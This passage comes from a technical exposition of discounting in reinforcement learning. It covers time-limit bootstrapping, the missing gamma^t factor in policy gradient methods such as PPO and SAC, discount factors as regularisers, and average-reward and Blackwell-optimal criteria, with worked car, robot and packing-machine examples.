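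The update used one observed step and no knowledge of how the leading car behaves. The random next states average out over many visits. With a separate table entry for each state and action, the estimates converge to the true best values if the machine keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Most of the target comes from another estimate rather than an observed reward, which is called *bootstrapping*, and a larger γ gives that estimate more weight. An error in one state's estimate therefore spreads to the states before it, shrinking by a factor of γ with each step back.

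### When the clock runs out

Training runs must stop at some point, often after a fixed number of steps, so that the simulator can restart. If the code treats this time limit like a crash, it drops the $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ term and trains the estimate as though no rewards would follow.

Consider the car that never accelerates and stays 40 metres back, with a reward of $-100$ per second and a true value of $-1000$ at $\gamma=0.9$. If each training run lasts 20 steps, one visit in 20 to this state falls on the last step. A value estimate that cannot see the clock has to average over both cases, and settles where

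$$v=-100+0.9\times\tfrac{19}{20}\,v,$$

which gives $v\approx-690$. The mistake makes a permanently bad position look almost a third less bad than it is. In effect, it adds a one-in-twenty chance of stopping at every step and reduces γ from 0.9 to 0.855. Longer runs shrink the error, but a larger γ enlarges it: at $\gamma=0.99$ the estimate is about half the true value with 100-step runs and about 9% off with 1000-step runs.

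The right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the limit only makes training convenient, the code should restart the simulator but keep the bootstrapped term, because the real car would have driven on. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, reports true endings and time-outs separately so that programmers can do this. If the task really ends at the limit, the remaining time affects future rewards and should be included in the state. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) included the remaining time in the state for simulated robots with a hard limit of 1000 steps, following a 2018 paper on time limits by Pardo and colleagues.

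It would be a mistake to include the clock as an input to a controller that will later run for hours, because the controller can learn that nothing after the final step matters and let the gap drift in the last few seconds of each training run.

### The discounted policy gradient

Q-learning has to find the action with the largest estimated value at every step, which is hard when the action is a continuous quantity such as acceleration, and harder still when it consists of 30 motor commands at once. Policy gradient methods avoid this search. The controller's parameters $\theta$ determine a probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for each action. The algorithm estimates the direction in which changing $\theta$ would raise $J$ fastest, and moves $\theta$ a small step in that direction.

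To derive this direction, write the value of a state as the average value of its actions:

$$v^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v^\pi(s')].$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the expected return when the controller $\pi$ takes over after the first action. Changing $\theta$ has two effects. It changes the action probabilities in $s$ itself, and it changes the value of whatever state comes next. The product rule separates them:

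$$\nabla v^\pi(s)=g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla v^\pi(s')\big],\qquad g(s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The same equation holds at $s'$, at the state after that, and so on. Substituting repeatedly and averaging over starting states gives

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g(s_t)\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\gamma(s)\,g(s),$$

where

$$d^\gamma(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$$

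is the *discounted state distribution*. It gives each state a weight according to how often the machine visits it, with later visits counting for less. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the term $g(s)$ equals the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the controller's own actions, so a program can estimate it from experience without a model.

The factor γ now appears twice. The γ inside $Q^\pi$ reduces the weight of rewards that come long after an action, and the $\gamma^t$ outside it reduces the weight of actions taken late in the run.

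One can draw a state from $d^\gamma$ by stopping the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and keeping the last state, as *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes. This gives only one usable state per run. Philip Thomas's alternative, in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2014), keeps every state and multiplies its contribution by $\gamma^t$. But at $\gamma=0.99$, the state 500 steps into a run has a weight of only 0.0066. Even if all the states in a 1000-step run were independent, the weighted average would be about as noisy as an unweighted average of 199 states.

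### PPO and SAC

Santana introduces policy gradients through REINFORCE, an older algorithm that estimates $Q^\pi$ with the return observed in each run. That return is noisy, so PPO and most other modern methods also train a second neural network, the *critic*, to estimate values. The controller is then called the *actor*.

PPO first runs the current controller and stores the states, actions and rewards. It trains the critic to predict discounted returns, then uses the predictions to calculate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. In its simplest form, the advantage is $r+\gamma\hat v(s')-\hat v(s)$. If the critic values the car's first state at $-300$ and the next at $-210$, accelerating has an advantage of $-104-189+300=7$, so PPO makes this acceleration more likely in that state. PPO goes through the stored data several times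 in small random batches, but once an action with a positive advantage has become, say, 20% more likely than before, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. PPO then discards the data and collects more with the new controller.

Most versions of PPO compute the advantage from several steps, using a second factor $\lambda$ that shortens the horizon. The critic's prediction error at each step counts $\gamma\lambda$ times as much as the error at the previous step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the common choice $\lambda=0.95$, this product is about 0.94, so the weights span about 17 steps rather than the 100 given by $\gamma$ alone. The critic's predictions still cover the longer horizon, so $\lambda$ mainly determines how much the algorithm relies on them.

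Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores old data in a large replay buffer and reuses it many times. Its critic estimates $Q$ with a target like that of Q-learning, plus a bonus for randomness in the controller's actions, which encourages exploration. SAC then updates the actor to favour actions with higher estimates in states drawn from the buffer. It uses γ only in the critic's target.

### The missing factor

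Neither algorithm normally multiplies its actor updates by $\gamma^t$. PPO draws its batches uniformly, so a state 500 steps into a run counts as much as the first. SAC draws states from a buffer that several past controllers have filled. Thomas pointed out in 2014 that the usual updates leave out the factor, and asked whether those updates might be the gradient of some other objective.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that in general they are not. Their example has two states. In the first, the controller either moves on to the second with probability $p_1$ or ends the run. In the second, it collects a reward of 1 with probability $p_2$. The discounted return is $\gamma p_1p_2$. A separate parameter controls each probability, through a smooth S-shaped curve with slope $p_1'$ or $p_2'$, and the two updates are

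$$\text{with }\gamma^t:\ (\gamma p_1'p_2,\ \gamma p_1p_2'),\qquad\text{without }\gamma^t:\ (\gamma p_1'p_2,\ p_1p_2').$$

Without the outer discount, the second component is too large by a factor of $1/\gamma$, because the controller reaches the second state one step after the first. The uncorrected update is then not the gradient of any smooth function. In such a gradient, the rate at which the first component changes with the second parameter must equal the rate at which the second component changes with the first. Here the two rates are $\gamma p_1'p_2'$ and $p_1'p_2'$, which differ whenever $\gamma<1$.

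The flaw is harmless in this example because both components still point towards higher probabilities, but Nota and Thomas also constructed a case where it is harmful. The controller has one parameter, which sets the probability $p$ of choosing action 1 in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns $1$ and action 2 earns $-1$. In the second, action 1 earns $-2$ but leads to a reward of $100$, while action 2 earns $2$ but leads to a reward of $-100$. Always choosing action 1 therefore earns $99$ in total, and always choosing action 2 earns $-99$. At $\gamma=0$, only immediate rewards count, so the first state contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$. The correct factor $\gamma^1=0$ would remove the second contribution, and $p$ would rise to 1. Without that factor, the sum is negative and $p$ falls to 0, which gives the worst possible controller by both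 the discounted and the undiscounted return.

They set $\gamma=0$ to keep the arithmetic short, but note that long tasks can produce the same failure with $\gamma$ at 0.99 or above. The example requires different states to share parameters, as they do in every neural network.

Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, including PPO and SAC. All eight left out the explicit outer discount, and only one of the eight original papers pointed this out. Two described the gradient incorrectly. The SAC paper's appendix cites Thomas for the claim that such methods optimise average reward instead, but Nota and Thomas consider this an overstatement. Zhang and colleagues explain that Thomas's result assumes the controller has no influence on how often each state occurs. This assumption fails for a controller that brakes or accelerates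 a car.

In their October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas state that the theorem covers only updates that use fresh data from the current controller, exact action values and a sum over whole runs. It doesn't cover PPO, whose objective for one stored batch does have a gradient because the data stay fixed while the controller changes. It also doesn't cover SAC, whose updates use replayed states and a randomness bonus. The missing factor shows that neither algorithm simply performs gradient ascent on the discounted return, but the theorem doesn't prove that either one goes wrong.

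### Does putting it back help?

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a corrected version that included $\gamma^t$, on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor. They ran each setting 30 times, with a separate search for the best learning rate. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12 combinations, even though both versions were scored by the discounted return, which the correction is meant to improve.

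They suspected that the later parts of a run help the neural network learn useful internal features, and that the corrected version loses most of this benefit because it gives those parts so little weight. To check, they built a third version with two outputs on the same network. One output controlled the robot and was trained with the factor $\gamma^t$. The other was trained with the remaining weight, $1-\gamma^t$, and did not directly control the robot. In all 8 tasks where ordinary PPO had outperformed the corrected version, the third version did too, and in 5 of them it roughly matched ordinary PPO by the end of training.

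Then they reversed the sign of every reward after the point where $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05, which is 59 steps into the run at $\gamma=0.95$. Behaviour that was good early on was now bad later, even though the later rewards barely affected the discounted return. The corrected version beat ordinary PPO by a wide margin in 10 of 12 tasks. Leaving out $\gamma^t$ therefore seems to help when a run looks much the same throughout, as steady walking does, and to hurt when the later part calls for different behaviour. The controllers received the time step as an input, so they could in principle have behaved differently before and after the switch. Ordinary PPO still did worse, presumably because the later part dominated its updates.

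*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the uncorrected update still converges to the best discounted return if the controller has a separate set of action probabilities for every state, every state is a possible start, and the algorithm knows the exact action values. This is compatible with Nota and Thomas's bad example because, with separate parameters, leaving out $\gamma^t$ changes only how fast each state's action probabilities move. With shared parameters, a change that improves the controller's actions in one state can worsen them in another, and the weight on each state then determines which one the update favours.

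Wang and colleagues also worked out which version converges faster. Late in training, with the same fixed step size and a single best action in every state, the uncorrected method's remaining error divided by the corrected method's tends to the average over states of

$$\frac{d^\gamma(s)}{d(s)},$$

where $d$ is the undiscounted state distribution, both taken for the best controller. Suppose the machine spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in another. If the discounted weights are 90% and 10%, the ratio is about 0.81 and the uncorrected method is ahead. If they are 50% each, the ratio is about 1.56 and it falls behind, because it gives too little attention to a state that matters more to the discounted return.

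For general controllers, the total difference between the two distributions is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$, so it disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The constant can be large. If the only guarantee is that half of all runs end within 100 steps, the bound is $400(1-\gamma)$, which is 4 at $\gamma=0.99$. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the bound is informative only above $\gamma=0.995$.

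The experiments used neural networks in two small grid worlds and on a swinging two-link arm, with 10 random seeds for each setting. The corrected and uncorrected versions generally behaved more alike as γ rose. At smaller values of γ, the uncorrected version could learn faster, though in one grid world the corrected version sometimes improved sooner at the start.

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, suggests that the uncorrected method approximates gradient ascent on the undiscounted return rather than the discounted one, and that the discount inside the critic causes the error. This error is at most proportional to $1-\gamma$. If γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the learning rate falls, for example with a learning rate of $1/i$ and $\gamma=1-1/i$ at update $i$, the method regains the usual guarantee for gradient ascent on the undiscounted return.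 Engineers mostly keep γ fixed, so this guarantee doesn't apply to what they run.

For a machine that has to keep working for hours, leaving out $\gamma^t$ seems more sensible, because the correct gradient at $\gamma=0.99$ gives almost no weight to the controller's behaviour after the first few hundred steps. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives more stable training and less noise as the reasons for the omission, and *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) adopts the undiscounted distribution as common practice. But without the factor, training is no longer guaranteed to increase the discounted return.

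### Training with a lower discount factor

Discounting in the critic can help even when engineers care about the undiscounted total. Zhang and colleagues tried PPO on simulated robots with critic discount factors $\gamma$ of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, and scored the results by undiscounted return. The best value was always below 1, and $\gamma=1$ usually made performance worse, so in these tests the discount factor was a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

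Part of the reason is that discounting reduces noise in the return. If each reward varies independently with a variance of 1, the return has a variance of $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ over a long run. That is about 5 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 50 at $\gamma=0.99$, whereas an undiscounted total over 1000 steps has a variance of 1000. When an action's effects die out within a second or two, most of the extra noise comes from later rewards that the action doesn't affect, and a lower $\gamma$ filters it out. But discounting also biases the estimate by shrinking the action's delayed effects. At $\gamma=0.99$, an effect that appears 500 steps later almost disappears from the estimate.

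Zhang and colleagues found that noise was not the only problem. In one experiment they gave the critic extra sample transitions from each state, which should reduce noise and improve learning. At $\gamma=0.99$ this worked roughly as expected. At $\gamma=1$ it made performance clearly worse in 4 of 6 tasks, apparently because the critic predicted values poorly in states it had not trained on.

In another experiment, they replaced discounting with a fixed horizon, so the critic predicted the plain sum of the next $H$ rewards. When the network learned only horizons up to $H$, an intermediate $H$ usually worked best. When it always learned all 1024 horizons and the controller used only the prediction for a chosen $H$, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. The network had enough capacity for long horizons, but different horizons seemed to need different internal features, and the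 features for long horizons were harder to learn alone. These experiments left out PPO's usual multi-step advantage, so the best γ in a standard setup may differ.

Scarce data are another reason to lower γ. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies planning with a model estimated from a limited number of samples. When $\gamma=0$ and the rewards are known, the best action doesn't depend on the model, so errors in the model do no harm. As γ rises, more controllers could be optimal for some model, and the planner has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the estimates. This is overfitting, as when a curve with too many parameters follows the noise in its data. The paper's bound on the loss has one part that falls as γ rises, because the plan becomes less short-sighted, and another that grows with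 γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ for planning can therefore be lower than the one used to judge the result, and it rises as data accumulate.

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that, in methods that learn values from samples, lowering γ amounts to adding an explicit penalty on the value estimates, of the kind that statisticians use against overfitting. Replacing γ by a smaller $\gamma'$ in the target $r+\gamma\hat v(s')$ subtracts $(\gamma-\gamma')\hat v(s')$ from the target, which pulls large estimates towards zero.

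Work from 2026 does not settle on a value for $\gamma$. *Crazyflow* trains PPO with a short horizon, while the clustered-reward experiments in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* favoured longer horizons for sparse rewards. Experiments on average return cannot show that a lower $\gamma$ is safe. A low $\gamma$ is useful only if the important consequences arrive within the shorter horizon, and for the car that did not brake at $\gamma=0.8$, they arrived after it.

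### What neural networks take away

The convergence results for value iteration and Q-learning assume that changing the value of one state leaves the others alone. A neural network cannot do that, since all states share its weights. A very small approximator shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it has one weight $w$ and estimates the values of two successive states as $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is $w=0$. An update at the first state gives

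$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(\gamma\cdot2w-w)=\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]\,w.$$

Whenever $\gamma>0.5$, the update increases the magnitude of $w$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and a hundred updates multiply it by more than 10,000. Raising the estimate for the first state also raises the one for the second, so the target rises faster than the estimate.

Updating the second state just as often fixes the problem here. If the run ends at that state, each update there multiplies $w$ by 0.6, which more than undoes the growth. Data from the current controller would contain both states equally often, but a replay buffer full of older data may not. For estimating a fixed controller's value, Nota and Thomas cite a proof that simple bootstrapping converges if the approximator is linear in its weights and the data come from the controller itself. The proof does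 not extend to nonlinear approximators such as neural networks, where the same method can diverge. Engineers reduce the risk with techniques such as computing targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, which often work well but do not restore the guarantee.

Policy gradient methods have a weaker guarantee. If the gradient estimates are unbiased, the objective is smooth enough and the learning rate is suitable, the true gradient shrinks to zero. That may happen at a controller that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would score far higher. Nota adds that the existing convergence proofs require the controller's log-probabilities to change at a bounded rate as the parameters change, which standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

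The bound $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ still holds for a neural network, but nobody knows $\varepsilon$, the network's largest error in any state. Training reduces the critic's average error over the states in its data, and a controller that already follows the leading car well rarely reaches a state with a 5-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second. The critic may be wrong by thousands in such states even when its average error is small.

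## Discounted reward compared with average reward

Engineers who train a controller on a discounted sum often judge it afterwards by its undiscounted total or average reward. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, call the discounted objective a crutch when long-run average performance is the real target. Training directly for the average removes the discount factor γ, but then anything that lasts only a limited time has no effect on the objective, and for a car that can include most of what matters.

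### Average reward and differential values

The *average reward* of a controller is its long-run reward per step:

$$\bar r(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\Big].$$

In steady traffic, the car that stays 40 metres back has an average reward of $-100$. The active controller from the first section closes the gap within seconds, so its average reward is 0. A controller that took an hour to close the gap would also average 0, because a single hour has no effect on an average over infinite time. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, describe the average-reward objective as focusing on steady-state behaviour and leaving out transient performance.

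The *differential value function* recovers the missing part. It adds up how far each reward lies above or below the average:

$$h^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(r_t-\bar r(\pi)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

For the active controller starting 40 metres back, this is about $-336$, the total cost of closing the gap. The hour-long controller would have a far lower differential value. (If the machine moves in a fixed cycle, the sum can oscillate for ever, and the exact definition averages its partial sums.)

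Discounted values contain both quantities. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the following formula to Blackwell's 1962 paper:

$$v_\gamma^\pi(s)=\frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}+h^\pi(s)+e(\gamma),$$

where the error $e(\gamma)$ shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The active controller's discounted value is $-294$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $-331$ at $\gamma=0.99$, on its way to $-336$. The car that stays 40 metres back goes from $-1000$ to $-10{,}000$. As γ rises, differences in average reward therefore dominate the ranking, and the differential value decides between controllers with equal averages.

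The best average reward $\bar r^*$ has its own Bellman equation:

$$\bar r^*+h^*(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[h^*(s')\big]\Big).$$

The average-reward equation has no γ, but it has an extra unknown, $\bar r^*$, which an algorithm has to learn along with the values. The equation also determines $h^*$ only up to an additive constant, since adding 10 to every state's value changes both sides equally. This doesn't affect the controller's choices, because the ranking of actions stays the same.

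### Tasks with no natural discount

Dewanto and Gallagher separate tasks with a real discount, such as those with the random endings and the money discussed earlier, from tasks in which the designer introduces γ for convenience. For money, γ corresponds to an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step. At $\gamma=0.99$ and one decision per second, that is about 1% per second. To match an interest rate of 5% per year, γ must be about 0.9999999985, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 20 years. Interest therefore does not explain the usual settings of γ, even in tasks that involve money.

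*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives data-centre cooling, internet routing and warehouse inventory as examples of *continuing tasks*, which run on without separate episodes. *RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) adds walking robots. The physics of a cooling system does not determine a value for the discount factor γ.

### Blackwell optimality

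Suppose a delivery robot can repeat a five-step round that ends with a reward of 5, or a ten-step round that ends with a reward of 20. The averages are 1 and 2 per step. From the depot, the discounted returns are

$$\frac{5\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}},$$

and the longer round wins only if $\gamma^5>1/3$, or γ above about 0.803. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the same threshold for a choice between two loops.

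A γ that is too low can also keep a machine from reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes six positions in a row with the goal at one end. If the five steps from the far end to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order, and staying at the far end costs 1 per step, then staying there forever has the lowest discounted cost for any positive γ below about 0.916. Minimising average cost sends the machine to the goal, because staying at the far end costs 1 per step forever and staying at the goal costs nothing.

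Blackwell proved that in every problem with finitely many states and actions, some controller is best for all γ above a threshold below one. Such a controller is called *Blackwell-optimal*, and it also has the highest average reward. In the proof, the values of a fixed controller solve a finite set of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two controllers' values at the same state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Only finitely many controllers assign one action to each state, so there is a threshold below one above which their ranking at each state no longer changes.

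Below it, the ranking can change more than once. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays 6 after one step and $-8$ after two. The third pays $8/3$ and then $-16/9$ at the same times. Their returns are

$$1,\qquad 6\gamma-8\gamma^2,\qquad \tfrac83\gamma-\tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2.$$

The first option wins when $\gamma$ is below $1/4$ or above $1/2$, and the second wins between those values. The third ties with the first at $\gamma=3/4$. An engineer who sees the same controller win at $\gamma=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.2$ therefore cannot assume that it wins at $\gamma=0.4$. By adding more steps, Grand-Clément and Petrik can make the ranking of two controllers switch any number of times, at any values of $\gamma$ they choose.

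All three options give zero reward after the second step, so they all have an average reward of 0. Average reward therefore does not distinguish the first option, whose rewards total 1, from the second, whose rewards total −2. Blackwell optimality does distinguish them, and it is the stricter requirement.

The threshold needed for planning is the one above which *every* discounted-optimal controller is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik call it the Blackwell discount factor. It is $3/4$ in their example, although the first option is already optimal from $1/2$ onwards, because a planner set to exactly $3/4$ might return the third. They prove that it always lies below $1-\eta$, where

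$$\eta=\frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N},\qquad N=2n-1,\qquad L=2n\,q\,m^{2n}\,4^n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, $m$ is a common denominator for all probabilities and rewards, and $q$ is the largest numerator among the rewards. For the three-state robot in the value iteration example, whose true threshold is about 0.707, $n=3$, $m=1$ and $q=2$, which gives $\eta\approx1.3\times10^{-18}$. In double precision, $1-\eta$ rounds to 1, and value iteration would need about $5\times10^{18}$ sweeps to cut its error a thousandfold.

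Linear programming can solve the problem in polynomial time even at this γ, because the number of digits in γ grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is a theoretical gain, but the formula for γ requires every transition probability as an exact fraction, which a learning algorithm does not have. Naik and colleagues point out that the critical γ depends on how long actions take to affect rewards, and nobody knows this in advance for an unfamiliar machine. The theorem also covers only finite problems, so it does not guarantee that a threshold exists for a car with a continuous range of gaps and speeds.

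### Ranking controllers that a network can represent

Naik and colleagues make a stronger objection, which applies even with a sensible γ. In the usual definition, a controller is optimal if no other controller has a higher value in any state. Such a controller exists when the action in each state can be set independently of the others, but there may be none among the controllers that a neural network can represent.

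For example, suppose a packing machine alternates between loading and unloading at each step. Its controller is too simple to tell the two apart, so it must always run the machine at the same speed. Running fast earns a reward of 3 while loading and 0 while unloading, and running slowly earns 1 while loading and 2.1 while unloading.

| Speed | γ | Value when loading | Value when unloading | Mean of the two |
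|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 15.79 | 14.21 | 15.0 |
| Slow | 0.9 | 15.21 | 15.79 | 15.5 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 2.73 | 3.47 | 3.1 |

Running fast is better when starting from loading, and running slowly is better when starting from unloading, so a state-by-state comparison ranks neither above the other. A controller that ran fast while loading and slowly while unloading would be better than both from every state, but this machine cannot represent it.

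Comparing any two controllers requires combining the values of all states into a single number, with a weight for each state. Naik and colleagues prefer to weight each state by the fraction of time $d_\pi(s)$ that the machine spends there under the controller $\pi$. They also consider weighting states by how often the machine starts in them, but object that this gives too much importance to the early part of a long life, since the machine may never return to those states.

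With those weights, γ drops out of the ranking. If the first state follows the distribution $d_\pi$, every later state follows it too, because that distribution describes the machine's settled behaviour. The expected reward is then $\bar r(\pi)$ at every step, and

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\gamma^\pi(s)=\bar r(\pi)\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last column of the table shows this. The average rewards are 1.5 and 1.55, and each mean equals the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Changing γ rescales both scores by the same factor, so slow scores higher at every γ. The ranking is the same for any fixed set of weights over time with a finite sum, not only exponential discounting. This excludes the weights $1/(1+t)$, whose sum is infinite.

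Naik and colleagues argue that a discounted algorithm can fail to maximize average reward, depending on its γ. For the delivery robot at $\gamma=0.7$, the discounted value averaged over the states each controller visits is 3.33 for the short round and 6.67 for the long one. But Q-learning compares the two actions at the depot, where the short round is worth 1.44 and the long one 0.83, so it picks the short round. The long round's high average comes largely from the steps just before the reward of 20, which is still far away at the depot.

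The argument depends heavily on the choice of weights. The objective $J$ from the first section uses a starting distribution $\rho_0$ that is the same for every controller. It gives each controller one number, so it ranks all of them, including those that a small network can represent. For the packing machine at $\gamma=0.9$, fast has the higher $J$ if more than about 73% of runs start with loading, and otherwise slow does. If every run starts with loading, fast has the higher $J$ for $\gamma$ below about 0.952, and slow does above that. Maximizing $J$ is therefore an optimization problem whose answer depends on $\gamma$, so the paper's title is wrong about $J$, although it is right about state-by-state optimality.

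Whether $J$ is a sensible objective depends on the machine. A racing drone that flies for ten seconds at a time takes off thousands of times, so the weight $J$ gives to its starting states is reasonable. A cooling controller may start once and run for years, and with $\gamma=0.99$ its score would depend almost entirely on the first few hundred decisions. For that controller, Naik and colleagues have the stronger argument.

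The usual policy gradient code maximizes neither the discounted objective $J$ nor average reward exactly, because it omits the outer factor $\gamma^t$ from the gradient but keeps $\gamma$ in the critic.

### What discounting makes easier

With bounded rewards, the discounted return is finite and the contraction proof described earlier works no matter how the machine moves between states. Average-reward theory needs assumptions about these movements. Hisaki and Ono assume that under any controller the machine settles into the same long-run pattern from every starting state. A robot that can break permanently violates this assumption. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that a weaker assumption, that every controller leads to a single set of states which the machine keeps revisiting, is NP-hard to check even with a complete model. They also note that the Bellman operator for average reward is not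 a contraction, and that a tiny change in the controller can change the average reward abruptly.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and 0 forever once it breaks. If it never breaks, its average reward is 1. If it breaks with a probability of one in a million per step, it will eventually break, so its average reward is 0. At $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted return falls only from 100 to about 99.99. A gradient method can use this small, smooth change, but it gets no useful direction from an average reward that is 0 for every positive breakdown probability. The drawback of discounting is that the return hardly falls even though the machine will eventually break permanently.

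Average-reward problems can also require a lot of data. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, study ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor that changes on a schedule during training. They assume a finite problem and a simulator that can sample any action in any state on demand. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples that guarantees an estimate of the best average reward within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

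$$|S|\,|A|\,\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the gap between the highest and lowest differential values. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this number by 8. To find a controller whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, their bound uses fifth powers instead, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 32. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and Jiao and colleagues cite a more complicated method that needs only squares.

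### Which preferences a discounted sum can represent

Constant discounting became standard largely for practical reasons, such as making precise theorems possible, according to Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. Pitis asked instead what a rational designer's preferences would have to look like. Seven axioms, which include the usual ones for expected utility and a requirement that plans stay consistent over time, lead to a utility of the form

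$$u(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(s')\big].$$

This looks like the Bellman equation, but the factor $\Gamma$ can differ between states and actions. It can exceed 1 for a while, as long as there is discounting in the long run. A constant γ is therefore a special case that rationality alone doesn't require. Pitis also shows that some problem with a constant γ gives the best controller its true utility. That problem can give other controllers the wrong utilities, which matters when a network cannot represent the best one.

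Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the extra condition that a given γ imposes on top of the four standard axioms of expected utility. Take two possible futures, A and B, and one second of driving, $x$. At $\gamma=0.9$, compare two gambles on a coin that lands heads with probability $1/(1+\gamma)$, or about 53%:

- Heads gives $x$ followed by A, and tails gives B at once.
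- Heads gives $x$ followed by B, and tails gives A at once.

The designer has to be indifferent between them. The delayed future is slightly more likely, and this exactly offsets the discount, so both gambles are worth

$$\frac{r(x)+\gamma u(A)+\gamma u(B)}{1+\gamma}.$$

Together with the standard axioms, this indifference holds exactly when some reward function with discount factor γ reproduces the designer's preferences.

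One of the standard axioms, continuity, is hard to accept for safety-critical machines. Suppose a designer prefers a fast drive to a slow one, and a slow drive to a crash. Continuity requires the designer to accept some small enough risk of a crash to get the fast drive. If the designer refuses every such risk, no reward function can represent those preferences, whatever the value of γ.

### Experiments on simulated robots

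In the PPO experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, setting $\gamma=1$ usually made performance worse. Unlike PPO with $\gamma=1$, average-reward methods subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which keeps the critic's targets from growing with the length of the run.

Hisaki and Ono built such a method from Soft Actor-Critic. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, the critic's target for one observed step is

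$$r-\xi+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\xi$ is a slowly updated estimate of the average reward. The algorithm gets $\xi$ from the critic itself, by averaging the highest estimated action values over a random batch of stored states. This works because adding a constant to all values leaves the Bellman equation satisfied, so the algorithm can fix that constant by requiring the average value to equal the average reward. Using each batch's noisy average directly, without smoothing, made learning much worse on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant.

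If a run ended with a fall and earned nothing afterwards, its average reward would be 0 however well the robot had walked before. Hisaki and Ono therefore restart the robot after a fall, subtract a penalty from the reward, and treat the successive attempts as one endless run. An earlier average-reward method had fixed this penalty at 100. In a comparison of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant, 10 worked best and the others lowered performance. Their algorithm, RVI-SAC, adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it when the robot falls more often than a chosen rate and lowering it when it falls less often.

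They compared RVI-SAC with ordinary SAC at discount factors of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999, and with ARO-DDPG, an earlier average-reward method. The tests covered six simulated robots, with 10 random seeds each and the total reward over 1000 steps as the score. The results appear as learning curves rather than a table of final scores:

| Robot | Can a fall end the run? | RVI-SAC against SAC with its best γ |
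|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | No | About equal; SAC needs $\gamma=0.999$ |
| HalfCheetah | No | Worse |
| Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid | Yes | Equal or better |

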